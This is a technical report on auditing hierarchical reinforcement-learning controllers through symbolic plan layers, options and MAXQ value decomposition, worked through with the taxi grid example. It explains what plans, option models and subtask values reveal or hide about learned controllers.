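# Symbolic Plan Layers for Auditing Learned Reinforcement-Learning Controllers

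## What a symbolic plan layer is and what an inspector wants from it

A symbolic plan layer is a planner, together with its model of the world, that sits above a set of learned controllers and chooses which subgoal they should work on next. Each controller is a policy, usually a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to pick the low-level actions for one subgoal. The planner works in symbols that a person can read, such as "passenger 1 is in the taxi". Researchers often add a plan layer because it helps the system learn faster. The plan also leaves a readable record of what the system ought to be doing at each moment, and an inspector would like to rely on that record.

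The standard example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, from Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2008). Four locations are marked red, green, blue and yellow, and the passenger's starting point and destination are each one of these. The taxi has six actions: four moves (north, south, east and west), Pickup and Putdown. It loses 1 point for every action and 10 for trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place, and it gains 20 for a delivery.

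Suppose a taxi starts five moves from a passenger who is waiting at red and wants to go to blue. A single neural policy trained on the whole job might produce this record: North, West, West, North, North, Pickup, South, South, East, East, East, South, South, Putdown. On a grid this small, anyone can see what the taxi is doing, but if the actions were joystick commands from a video game, their purpose would no longer be visible. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that writing the low-level policy as rules doesn't help much, because rules that detailed become too numerous to read. Their system, NEXUS, uses rules only at the top level, to choose among neural skills.

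If a planner sits above two controllers, one for fetching passengers and one for delivering them, the same trip also leaves a much shorter record, "pickup p1, drop p1", where p1 is the first passenger. Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues (2021) built such a system for up to three passengers in *RePReL*.

### The taxi as a decision process

Both versions of the taxi operate in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's position (at one of the four locations or in the taxi) and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. Each action has one certain outcome, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. Driving into a wall leaves the taxi where it was, with the usual penalty of 1.

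A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{k} \;\Big|\; \text{start in } s\Big]$$

Here r_k is the reward that arrives k steps after the start, and E is the average over everything that may happen under the policy π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. With γ = 1, the fourteen-action trip above is worth 20 − 14 = 6 points. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 4.4, because the 20 points arrive at the end and shrink the most. A value measures how well a policy does but doesn't identify the policy's goals, because any other fourteen-action route with the same rewards in the same order has the same value.

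### Operators and the labelling function

The planner works with operators rather than squares and compass moves. An operator is a symbolic action defined by its preconditions (what must hold before it applies) and its effects (what it makes true or false). *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a note on a planner for a mobile robot, describes each operator by a name with parameters, a precondition formula, and two lists of statements, one to add to the world model and one to delete from it. Kokel and colleagues write the two taxi operators as follows, where X is a passenger and L is a location.

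| | pickup(X) | drop(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | at(X, L); not in-taxi(X) | in-taxi(X); dest(X, L) |
| Effects | taxi-at(L); in-taxi(X) | taxi-at(L); at-dest(X); not in-taxi(X) |
| Controller stops when | in-taxi(X) | at-dest(X) |

Planning with these operators means matching preconditions to effects. In the paper's worked example, passenger p1 is at location r, the taxi is at l3, the destination is d1, and the goal is at-dest(p1). The operator drop(p1) would achieve the goal, but it needs in-taxi(p1), which is false at the start. The operator pickup(p1) makes in-taxi(p1) true, and its preconditions already hold. So the plan is pickup(p1) with L = r, then drop(p1) with L = d1. The planner never receives the map of the grid.

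Applied literally, the printed pickup operator adds taxi-at(r) and deletes nothing, so taxi-at(l3) stays true and the model has the taxi in two places. It also still has the passenger waiting at r while she rides in the taxi. The plan works for this goal anyway, and the working code may well fix these errors. But an inspector who read the predicted state off these operators would believe something false about a two-step plan in a toy world, even though every symbol is legible.

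*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses a labelling function, L: S → 2^P, to connect the symbols to the grid. The function takes a raw state and returns the set of symbols true in it. If the symbols record only the passenger's location and destination, the 500 taxi states fall into 20 groups of 25, and the states within a group differ only in the taxi's location.

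Everything an inspector reads about a plan's progress passes through this function. If it returns in-taxi(p1) while the passenger is still on the kerb, the record is wrong even though the planner and controller both worked as designed. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) note an early case of this problem in *STRIPS, a retrospective*. Their program for checking a plan's progress made no allowance for errors in the robot's sensor readings.

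The parts of the design come from separate traditions. Planning operators come from *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). Hierarchical reinforcement learning took shape around 2000 with Sutton, Precup and Singh's options, which package a policy with rules for starting and stopping, and Dietterich's MAXQ (published in 2000, though the copy cited above bears a later date). Illanes and colleagues credit Ryan (2002) with first using a symbolic planning model to guide a reinforcement learner. *PEORL* (2018) joined symbolic planning to hierarchical learning on the taxi task. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) extended this combination to deep networks in *SDRL* and called the result "interpretable by construction". Recent work still uses the design. *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025) applies the same pickup and drop operators to several taxis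 at once. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner passes one intermediate goal at a time to a learned low level and replans as new information comes back.

### Three questions for the inspector

In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes warned readers to distinguish an operator from the routine that carries it out. The planner applies operators to a model of the world, and only the routine moves the robot. When the routine is a trained neural network rather than handwritten code, an inspector who reads "pickup p1" needs to find out three things about the network.

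1. Does the controller pursue the subgoal that the plan assigns to it?
2. Does the symbolic model predict where the controller ends up and what reward it collects?
3. What does the controller do that no symbol describes?

A controller can reach a subgoal without pursuing it. Suppose a pickup controller was trained only with passengers who waited at red. It may have learned to drive to the passenger or to drive to red, and its records will look the same either way as long as passengers keep waiting there. What a controller learns depends on what its designers reward, whatever they name the skill. Emunds and colleagues gave each NEXUS skill its own reward and compared the resulting agents with others, including a hierarchical one, that had no separate skill rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparison agents mostly shot enemies, the main source of points, while the NEXUS agents acquired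 the intended skills more evenly. This supports the modest claim that a separate reward helps make a skill match its name. The evidence comes from a handful of games in which the researchers supplied object positions directly, so it doesn't show what a skill does in a new situation.

Early evidence on how well symbolic plans predict outcomes is discouraging. Fikes and Nilsson recall that when the SRI robot Shakey carried out its plans, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner expected. They had to write a monitor that checked after each step whether the rest of the plan could still succeed. Learned controllers have the same problem. Kokel and colleagues state that their planner treats operators as deterministic, while the learner's actions may have random outcomes.

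Illanes and colleagues define the requirement formally. A symbolic model is consistent with its environment if, for every operator, the optimal controller stops with probability 1, and the symbols true at the end are exactly those true at the start, minus the operator's deletions, plus its additions. They add that this is hard to arrange and assume it only in their proofs. The condition also concerns optimal controllers, and a trained network is rarely optimal. It also doesn't cover reward. The taxi operators have no entry for reward, so a fetch that loses 6 points and a fetch that loses 60 both count as pickup(p1).

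The question about undescribed behaviour goes back to what Fikes and Nilsson call the STRIPS assumption, that an operator changes only what is on its lists. An operator sometimes omits an effect even though the vocabulary has a symbol for it. In a Minecraft-like test world that Illanes and colleagues used, an agent that carries wood across a tool bench turns it into a plank, even if the plan needs wood. A monitor that rereads the symbols can detect this and adjust, and monitoring markedly improved their more flexible planner in that world.

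Such a monitor cannot help when the planner lacks the relevant symbol. In their office world, a robot delivers coffee and mail, and some cells carry a 10-point penalty if it steps on them. The planner's vocabulary has fourteen propositions about what the robot carries, has delivered and has visited, but none covers those cells. A robot that steps on one during every delivery therefore produces the same symbolic record as a robot that always walks around them. The penalty pushes training toward the careful robot, but an inspector who sees only the plan cannot tell which robot she has.

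### A plan that causes behaviour and a description that fits it

Someone could also record a thousand trips by the single neural policy from the start of this section and find that "pickup p1, drop p1" summarises all of them. That summary would be written after the trips, and nothing in the taxi would depend on it. The planner produces the same text before the taxi moves, and the program uses it to decide which controller runs.

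Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable by design, from post-hoc ones, which are produced after training. The survey classes systems that put a planner over learned policies as intrinsic. That seems right for the planner, but it is too generous for the controllers, which are as opaque as any other network.

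Changing a model's written reasoning and observing its action can show whether the text causes the action or only summarizes it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, apply this idea to driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. If the written decision determines the action, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the camera image must have no other route by which to restore the original choice. They also show that agreement between text and action is not enough, because a model can produce consistent text while computing its action along a path that bypasses the text. When they compared two versions of one driving model on 200 scenes, further training often improved the predicted trajectory even where the written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They call the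 coupling inconclusive, and an annotator's judgments on 200 scenes can't settle much, but the result is reason not to assume that the written reasoning determines the action.

A plan layer can pass part of this test by construction. If pickup(p1) is replaced with pickup(p2), the program of Kokel and colleagues gives the pickup controller a state description built around the second passenger. That description contains the taxi's location, where the passenger waits and whether she is aboard. It leaves out her destination and everything about the other passengers, so the controller cannot react to them. This helps an inspector, but it is a property of this design and not of plan layers in general. In NEXUS, every skill works from the full description of the objects on screen. One version of NEXUS also allows several rules to apply at once, for example when the submarine is low on oxygen and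 an enemy is close. A learned value network then picks the skill, so the rules explain which skills were available but not why one was chosen.

The plan causes the pickup controller to run, but whether that controller fetches passengers depends on what it learned in training. The word "pickup" fits the controller's behaviour so far, but it may still be wrong about what happens inside the network. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point with two models that match a phenomenon everywhere and yet differ in their internal structure. In the taxi example, one controller has learned to drive to the passenger and the other to drive to red. Overwriting the plan will not distinguish them while both passengers wait at red, but moving one of the passengers will.

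## How an option turns a learned policy into one step of a plan

A planner treats "pickup p1" as one action, though the controller may need five or fifty primitive actions to finish the fetch. This requires specifying where a fetch may begin and when it ends. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use the option to specify both.

An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π picks the primitive actions while the option runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops when it reaches a given state. For pickup(p1), the set I could contain every state in which the first passenger is waiting, π would be the trained network, and β would be 1 once she is aboard and 0 until then.

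An option can stop without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues give the example of an option for docking a robot with its battery charger. It can start only when the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. Designers may also want a time limit, which needs a stopping rule that depends on how long the option has been running. Options that can depend on what has happened since they started, but on nothing earlier, are called semi-Markov.

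### Choosing among options

Every action in an MDP takes one time step, but an option can take many. A planner that chooses only among options therefore faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which actions can last a random length of time. Defining an SMDP requires, for each state and action, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it.

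Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each run until it stops, is an SMDP. This holds because primitive transitions depend only on the current state and action, and the option's choices depend only on what has happened since it started. The start state and the option therefore determine the probability of every possible run, and so the distributions of the reward, end state and duration.

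The start state in this theorem is the full state, including the taxi's exact square. A plan layer uses symbolic states, and a single one may cover 25 squares from which a pickup takes quite different times. The theorem doesn't establish that the symbolic state alone determines the probabilities.

The record should include the option's name, because an inspector with only the states and actions would have to guess which option was running. Suppose one passenger waits at red, another waits at blue, and the taxi stands between them. The taxi's direction depends on whether pickup(p1) or pickup(p2) is running, and the taxi's state doesn't include that information.

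A system that runs every option to its end can't change course halfway. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the usual fix, which is to interrupt an option whenever choosing again has a higher expected reward than continuing. If the options themselves are fixed, interrupting them this way never lowers the expected reward. But the log of a system that interrupts options will contain pickups that ended with nobody in the taxi, which aren't faults.

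### The reward model and the transition model

To plan with an option, the planner needs to know what it will bring in and where it will end. Sutton and colleagues use two quantities. The reward model is the expected discounted reward from the start of the option until it stops, d steps later:

$$R(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_{d-1}\big]$$

The transition model gives each possible end state s′ a weight, namely the probability of stopping there after d steps, multiplied by the discount raised to the power d and summed over all durations:

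$$P_\gamma(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{d \ge 1} \gamma^{d}\,\Pr(\text{stop in } s' \text{ after } d \text{ steps})$$

Suppose the drive to red takes 4 or 6 steps with equal probability, depending on traffic, each step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 0.9. The discounted reward is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 ≈ −3.44 for the short drive and −4.69 for the long one, so the reward model gives their average, about −4.06. The arrival weight is the average of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531, about 0.594.

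If being at red is worth 20 points, then starting the drive is worth −4.06 + 0.594 × 20 = 7.81. Working out the two cases separately and averaging them gives the same answer. A planner that evaluates plans only by expected discounted reward needs just the −4.06 and the 0.594.

The weight of 0.594 combines the chance of arriving with the delay, so an inspector cannot tell from it alone how often the option reaches red. This taxi always arrives, but an option that reached red in a single step 66 times in 100, and otherwise stopped somewhere else, would have the same weight for red (0.9 × 0.66).

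The model also omits the spread of durations. A drive that takes 3 steps on 75% of trips and 16 steps on the rest has a reward model of −4.07 and an arrival weight of 0.593, almost the same as the original drive's. Yet it meets a five-step deadline 75% of the time instead of 50%, and it is 11 steps late when it misses. Replacing the original drive's durations with their average of 5 steps also barely changes the arrival weight, which becomes 0.9⁵ = 0.590. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) devotes a chapter to a simpler model of this kind, based on an option's expected length.

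Neither number describes the route. Two routes with the same length and total reward have identical models, even if they use different streets. The reward model includes penalties along the way, which the taxi operators leave out, but only as part of a total, so an inspector can't tell from −4.06 whether the taxi took a small penalty on every step or a large one on a single step.

The models let a planner skip the individual moves within an option. Sutton and colleagues tested them on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move has a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction. They gave the planner eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. With single moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of planning. With the hallway options and a goal in a hallway, every state had an accurate value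 after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner also needed single moves, because the hallway options stop only at hallways.

They also point out that if the option models are correct, the best plan over options achieves the value that the planner computed for it. They contrast this with planning over grouped states, which generally has no such guarantee even when its models are correct. A symbolic plan layer plans over both options and grouped states, so it can't simply inherit the guarantee. Learned option models also contain errors, which this report discusses later.

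### What an option's log contains

A useful log entry for an option has its name, start state, end state, duration and whether it succeeded. For example, an entry might record that pickup(p1) started in the centre square with p1 waiting at red, ended at red with p1 aboard, took 5 steps and succeeded. The success field has to come from a check of the symbols at the end, because options also stop for time limits, interruptions and lost chargers. Logging the reason for stopping also helps.

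With enough log entries, an inspector can recover some of the detail missing from the two model numbers. She can see that the durations are 4 and 6 rather than 3 and 16, and she can count failures separately for each kind of start state, but she still can't see the route. When Sutton and colleagues train a policy to choose among options, they treat each option as an "indivisible, opaque unit", and the learning rule uses only the start state, the end state, the duration and the discounted reward collected in between. A log with those fields is therefore enough to learn when to call an option without knowing what it does on the way.

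Options don't have to stay opaque, though, and much of the 1999 paper is about looking inside them. A designer can store an option's primitive steps next to its summary. For a neural controller, the inspector can then see the route the taxi took on this trip, but not the route it would take from a square where no logged trip began.

### Options learned end to end

So far, a person has decided what each option is for. In option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, the designer chooses only the number of options. The system uses the task's reward to learn each option's policy and termination condition, along with the policy that chooses among the options. In the basic version, every option may start in every state.

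Learning relies mainly on two update rules. The policy rule makes an action more likely under the current option when that action leads to higher reward. The termination rule uses the option's advantage, A = q − v, where q is the value of continuing with the current option and v is the average value of choosing again. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Waiting is not an Option* that this rule lowers the probability of stopping where the advantage is positive and raises it where the advantage is negative.

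If the system always chooses the best option, this rule can make an option more likely to stop but never more likely to continue. Suppose that in some state one option is worth 8 points and another is worth 7, so v = 8. If the better option is running, its advantage is 0 and the rule doesn't change its chance of stopping. If the other is running, its advantage is −1 and the rule makes it more likely to stop. Bacon and colleagues traced the problem to the more basic fact that primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP, so the reward alone gives no reason to have long options.

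In practice, options often shrink until each lasts a single step. In the Atari games that Harb and colleagues used, the average probability that an option would stop rose quickly to 100% when they did nothing to prevent it. Klissarov and colleagues describe another failure, in which one option runs through every episode and the rest go unused. In both cases the log is useless as a summary, because it is either as long as the list of primitive actions or has a single entry that covers the whole episode.

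The standard remedy is a deliberation cost, a penalty η for each switch. This replaces A with A + η in the termination rule. In the example above, η = 0.5 makes the better option continue (0 + 0.5 is positive) and still makes the worse one stop (−1 + 0.5 is negative). With η = 2, the worse option continues too. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs from task to task. In the Atari game Hero, Harb and colleagues report final scores of 2,625 without the cost, 20,100 with one of the better settings, and 0 with another.

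In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) compared several such costs in a four-room grid world, with four options and ten training runs per method. One cost was fixed, and one shrank as an option lasted longer. Their own cost equals the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. They had to fit it to that gap separately, because a system that sets its own switching cost to maximise reward will set it to zero.

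| Method | Steps to the goal | Steps per option | Switches to a different option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.46 | 7.4 |
| Fixed cost (0.01) | 30.2 | 2.33 | 5.2 |
| Duration-based cost | 68.7 | 27.28 | 1.0 |
| Value-gap cost | 19.1 | 2.99 | 5.0 |

Every method reached the goal in every test episode, so a success rate would not have revealed the collapse. The duration-based cost produced the shortest log, with about one switch per trip, but by far the longest trips. The runs varied a lot, and this is one small grid world, but the result suggests that a short log does not necessarily mean a good controller.

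Other remedies change the start and stop rules directly. The termination critic (Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2019) trains each option to stop in as predictable a state as possible. Interest functions (Khetarpal and colleagues, 2020) are learned functions that specify where an option is worth starting, replacing the assumption that it can start anywhere. Both seem a better fit for a plan layer than a switching penalty, because planning requires knowing where an option applies and where it ends up, while how long it lasts matters less. Klissarov and colleagues still list a general solution to option collapse as an open problem.

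### Where an option's name comes from

Even when option-critic avoids collapse, it identifies its options only by number. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 everywhere, including on the options' policies, stopping rules and values, leaves the system's behaviour and reward unchanged. Training for reward therefore does not favour any particular meaning for a number, and a second run may number similar behaviours differently.

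Klissarov and colleagues are more hopeful about this than the evidence seems to warrant. They write that with option-critic "interpretability naturally emerges", and they cite experiments in which options stopped at bottlenecks such as doorways. Harb and colleagues found a similar pattern in Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of corridors, where a deliberation cost led the options to stop mainly at intersections. But the researchers described the options this way only after training, and nothing in the training required the options to fit those descriptions. Ammoura and colleagues caution that their own results are not evidence of semantically specialised options.

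Methods for discovering options differ in whether they supply a name for each option before anyone watches it run. Some search the graph of states for bottlenecks and train one option to reach each of them, with a pseudo-reward (an artificial reward for reaching the subgoal) of 1 on arrival. If the bottleneck is a doorway, "go to this doorway" is a fair name for the option, because that is what training rewarded. Other methods train a second network to guess which option is running and reward the options for being easy to guess, which makes them distinguishable but not necessarily meaningful. More recent systems condition a language model on a written goal, which provides the name in advance, though whether the behaviour follows that goal is an open question.

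No approach has become standard. Klissarov and colleagues say that it is still unclear what makes a set of options good, and that discovering a set can take more data than solving the task without options.

A plan layer avoids the search by naming each option after its operator. The option for pickup(p1) stops when in-taxi(p1) becomes true, and the designer can train it with a pseudo-reward for making that happen. This training ties the name to how the option ends, but only in the states where it was trained. The same network may do something else in other states, as with the controller that had only learned to drive to red, and Abel notes that a single option can encode several unrelated behaviours.

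## How MAXQ splits a task and its value among subtasks

An option's reward model gives only a total, so an inspector can't see how much each part of a trip contributed. MAXQ, the method for which Dietterich devised the taxi task, divides that total among named subtasks. It has no symbolic planner. A designer lists the subtasks and specifies which may call which, and the system learns a policy for each one, including the top-level policy that picks the next subtask. The learned values are also divided by subtask, so an inspector can see how much reward a choice is expected to bring and during which subtask.

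### The task graph

The taxi has four subtasks. Root is the whole job, Get fetches the passenger, Put delivers the passenger, and Navigate(t) drives to the marked location t. The task graph shows which subtasks each one may call.

| Subtask | May call | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Get, Put | the passenger is at her destination |
| Get | Navigate(her location), Pickup | the passenger is in the taxi |
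| Put | Navigate(her destination), Putdown | the passenger is at her destination |
| Navigate(t) | North, South, East, West | the taxi is at t |

No subtask may call itself, directly or through another subtask. Get and Put both use Navigate, so the system has to learn to drive only once.

A subtask is defined by a termination predicate, a set of actions it may call, and a pseudo-reward function. The predicate divides the states into active ones, where the subtask may run, and terminal ones, where it stops immediately. The pseudo-reward function scores the terminal states. In his experiments, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to terminal states that met the subtask's goal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to the others. The ordinary reward of −1 per action still counts during training, so a subtask learns to reach its goal in few actions.

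Once a subtask has a policy, it is an option that stops with probability 0 in active states and 1 in terminal ones. The active states also limit when the subtask can be called, as preconditions do for an operator. Put isn't active until the passenger is aboard, so Root has to call Get first, even though no planner worked out that order.

While the taxi drives, the program keeps a stack of the calls in progress, for example Root, Get, Navigate(red), North. A log of the stack is more informative than "pickup p1, drop p1" because it shows which subtask each move belongs to.

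### Splitting the value

MAXQ uses two quantities. V(a, s) is the reward model of a, as for an option. If a is a primitive action, this is just its immediate reward. The completion function C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for finishing subtask i after a has stopped. Together they give the value of choosing a within subtask i:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

The completion function averages over the states s′ where a might stop and the number of steps N that it might take:

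$$C(i,s,a) = \sum_{s',N} P(s',N \mid s,a)\,\gamma^{N}\,Q(i,s',\pi_i(s'))$$

The value of a subtask is the Q-value of the action its policy picks, so the first equation applies again at each lower level until a policy picks a primitive action. The value of the whole task is therefore the reward for that primitive action plus one completion term for each level above it.

Suppose the passenger is waiting at red, four moves from the taxi, and her destination is six moves from red. With no discounting, the twelve actions cost 12 points and the delivery earns 20, so the starting state is worth 8. MAXQ splits the 8 points like this:

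| Term | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| V(North, s) | the first move | −1 |
| C(Navigate(red), s, North) | the other three moves to red | −3 |
| C(Get, s, Navigate(red)) | the pickup | −1 |
| C(Root, s, Get) | six moves, the putdown and the delivery | +13 |

The first three terms add up to −5, the value of Get. So fetching the passenger loses points on its own, and it is worth doing only because the taxi gains 13 points afterward in Root. If the drive to red takes the taxi away from the passenger's destination, we can use these numbers to explain the detour.

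The split also shows where a bad choice lowers the value. If the taxi drives one square away from red, it then needs five more moves to get there, so the completion term for Navigate becomes −5. The other terms stay the same, and the total drops to 6. If the taxi instead tries to pick up the passenger from where it stands, it loses 10 points immediately and still loses 5 over the rest of the fetch, which brings the total to −2. A learner without subtasks would store only the totals 8, 6 and −2, and an inspector would have to work out what went wrong in the two lower cases.

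Dietterich shows that such values exist for every policy that fits the hierarchy, including very bad ones. The terms add up because of how he defined them, so she can't take the fact that they add up as evidence that Get fetches passengers well.

Individual values can also be poor estimates. The taxi starts Put where it has just picked up the passenger and then usually drives to her destination. Dietterich notes that the system therefore learns the value of Putdown badly everywhere except at the four marked locations. These barely trained entries look the same as reliable ones in a table of values, so an inspector needs a second table that shows how often training updated each entry.

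Pseudo-rewards would distort the values of every subtask higher up if they entered the completion function, so MAXQ-Q, the learning algorithm, keeps two completion functions for each subtask. The subtask chooses its actions using the one that includes the pseudo-reward, and the calling subtask uses the one that leaves it out. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) describes the same arrangement as two value functions per task. The table above contains only real reward, so it shows what a choice should earn. To see why a subtask made that choice, an inspector has to look at the completion function that includes pseudo-rewards, which can favour a different action.

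### When every subtask is optimal and the whole is not

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it collects the most reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own rewards, including its pseudo-rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy. The proof is for values stored in tables and requires enough exploration, so it doesn't automatically apply to neural controllers.

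He illustrates the difference with a robot that has to get from a left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand room. Each move earns a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. The subtask Exit covers leaving the left room, and the designer has given both doors a pseudo-reward of 0. If the robot starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one, Exit takes it through the lower door, and the whole trip takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Going through the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6. The robot took the shortest route out of the first room and the shortest route from there to the goal, so an inspector who tested each subtask separately would find nothing wrong.

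If the designer gave the doors pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 instead, Exit would choose the upper door. But the designer would have to know in advance how far each door is from the goal, which is part of what the system is supposed to learn. Dean and Lin (1995) proposed starting with guessed values and using the solution to correct them. This reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it requires solving the problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

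The taxi task avoids this problem because each of its subtasks can finish in only one place. Get, for example, always ends at the passenger's location with her aboard.

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it makes a subtask independent of whatever called it. With equal pseudo-rewards, the robot can use the same Exit policy wherever the goal is. An inspector can also test Exit once and expect the same behaviour from the same square on every trip. A hierarchically optimal Exit would sometimes take a shorter route, but it would use different doors for different goals, so she could infer less about where the robot went from seeing "Exit" in a log.

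Designers also have to define each subtask's goal carefully. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as success. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves. Exit then brings it back, and the two subtasks alternate forever, with the log recording each one as a success. Dietterich says mistakes like this are easy to make.

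Even a hierarchically optimal policy may be worse than the best policy without a hierarchy. In one experiment, Dietterich gave the passenger a 0.3 probability of changing her destination once the taxi had driven one square from the pickup point. A taxi already running Navigate(blue) finishes that drive before responding to the change. MAXQ reached the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps. Flat Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state and has no subtasks, took about twice as long to reach the same level but then did better. MAXQ matched flat Q-learning once Dietterich allowed it to interrupt subtasks and choose again from Root after every move.

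Interruptions can also make a subgoal a poor guide to where the agent will go. Kaelbling (1993) built a navigation system in which the agent heads for a landmark and chooses a new one whenever it crosses into a new region. Dietterich observes that the agent typically never visits many of the landmarks it aims for. An inspector who took "go to landmark 5" as a prediction would usually be wrong, because it describes the direction of travel.

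### What a subtask may ignore

While the taxi is driving to red, it doesn't matter where the passenger wants to go next. Dietterich gives five conditions under which MAXQ can leave out such information without changing any of the values.

Each subtask is a Max node in the MAXQ graph. A variable satisfies Max node irrelevance for a subtask if, anywhere inside that subtask, it doesn't affect the rewards, the pseudo-rewards, when the subtask stops, or how the remaining variables change. The passenger's location and destination meet this condition for Navigate because they don't change the roads or the cost of a move. The condition resembles bisimulation, which groups states with equal rewards and equal chances of moving to each group, but it applies within a single subtask.

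Leaf irrelevance concerns only the immediate reward of a primitive action. A move always gives a reward of -1, so the system can store one number for North instead of one for each of the 500 states. Pickup needs two numbers, one for legal attempts and one for illegal ones.

Result distribution irrelevance applies when a variable has no effect on where a subtask ends. Wherever the taxi starts, it finishes Get at the passenger's location. The +13 in the example therefore depends only on where she was waiting and where she is going, which gives 16 combinations. This works for the taxi only because there is no discounting. With discounting, the 20 points would be worth less after a longer drive to the passenger.

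The termination condition applies to subtasks that always complete the subtask above them. When Put delivers the passenger, Root is finished as well. No reward remains, so C(Root, s, Put) is always 0 and the system doesn't need to store it.

Shielding applies to states in which a subtask can't run because it, or a task above it on every path from Root, has already terminated. For example, Put can't run while the passenger is on the kerb, so MAXQ needs no values for calling Put in those states.

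The table adds up Dietterich's counts of stored values for each part of the hierarchy.

| Part of the hierarchy | Without abstraction | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Flat Q-learning needs 3,000 values for the same problem. Without abstraction, MAXQ needs more than four times as many, and it converged more slowly than flat Q-learning in the experiment with the changing destination. Most of MAXQ's benefit therefore comes from ignoring irrelevant information, which dividing up the task makes possible.

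The conditions specify which variables each value may depend on. The −3 for the rest of the drive should depend only on the taxi's square and its target, and the +13 only on the passenger's starting point and destination. A table with the irrelevant variables removed satisfies this automatically, but a neural network that receives the full state might not. An inspector could test such a network by changing the taxi's starting square and checking whether the +13 changes.

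The conditions sometimes fail where a designer would expect them to hold. Dietterich gives the taxi a fuel tank and a 20-point penalty for running out. The penalty arrives in the middle of a drive, so Navigate's rewards depend on the fuel level, even though deciding when to refuel seems to be Root's job. His solution is to have the designer assign the penalty to Root by hand. Navigate's value then reflects only the driving itself, so an inspector who reads −3 for a drive on a nearly empty tank has to know to look under Root for the risk of running out.

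### Partial programs and the designer's part

Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines (1998), or HAMs, let the designer write more of the behaviour directly. Each machine is a small program with a fixed set of internal states. In some of these, called choice states, the program lists several possible actions and the system learns which is best. One of Parr's HAMs, which Dietterich tried to reproduce in MAXQ, was for a maze of hallways and obstacles. Its routines for following walls and backing away from them contained no choices, so an inspector could read them as ordinary code. HAM learning also finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but that policy's choices can depend on the whole stack of calls, so the same machine may behave differently when a different machine calls it.

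The MAXQ version learned about 10 times faster than flat Q-learning, but it was harder to write. Its subtask for leaving a hallway had to require the robot to exit at a different intersection from the one where it entered, because otherwise the robot would have learned to step straight back. It also stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning and 4,300 for Parr's method. The maze had no irrelevant variables to leave out, so MAXQ didn't reduce the number of stored values as it had in the taxi task.

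Andre and Russell's ALisp (2002) extends choice states to a full programming language, a version of Lisp in which the designer can leave some decisions open. It also adds a third term to the value, for the reward that arrives after a subtask ends. In the two-room example, this term would hold the −2 and −6 received beyond the doors. The robot could then choose the better door without the other two terms having to depend on the goal's position. ALisp thus achieves hierarchical optimality and keeps much of the abstraction that Dietterich had thought was incompatible with it.

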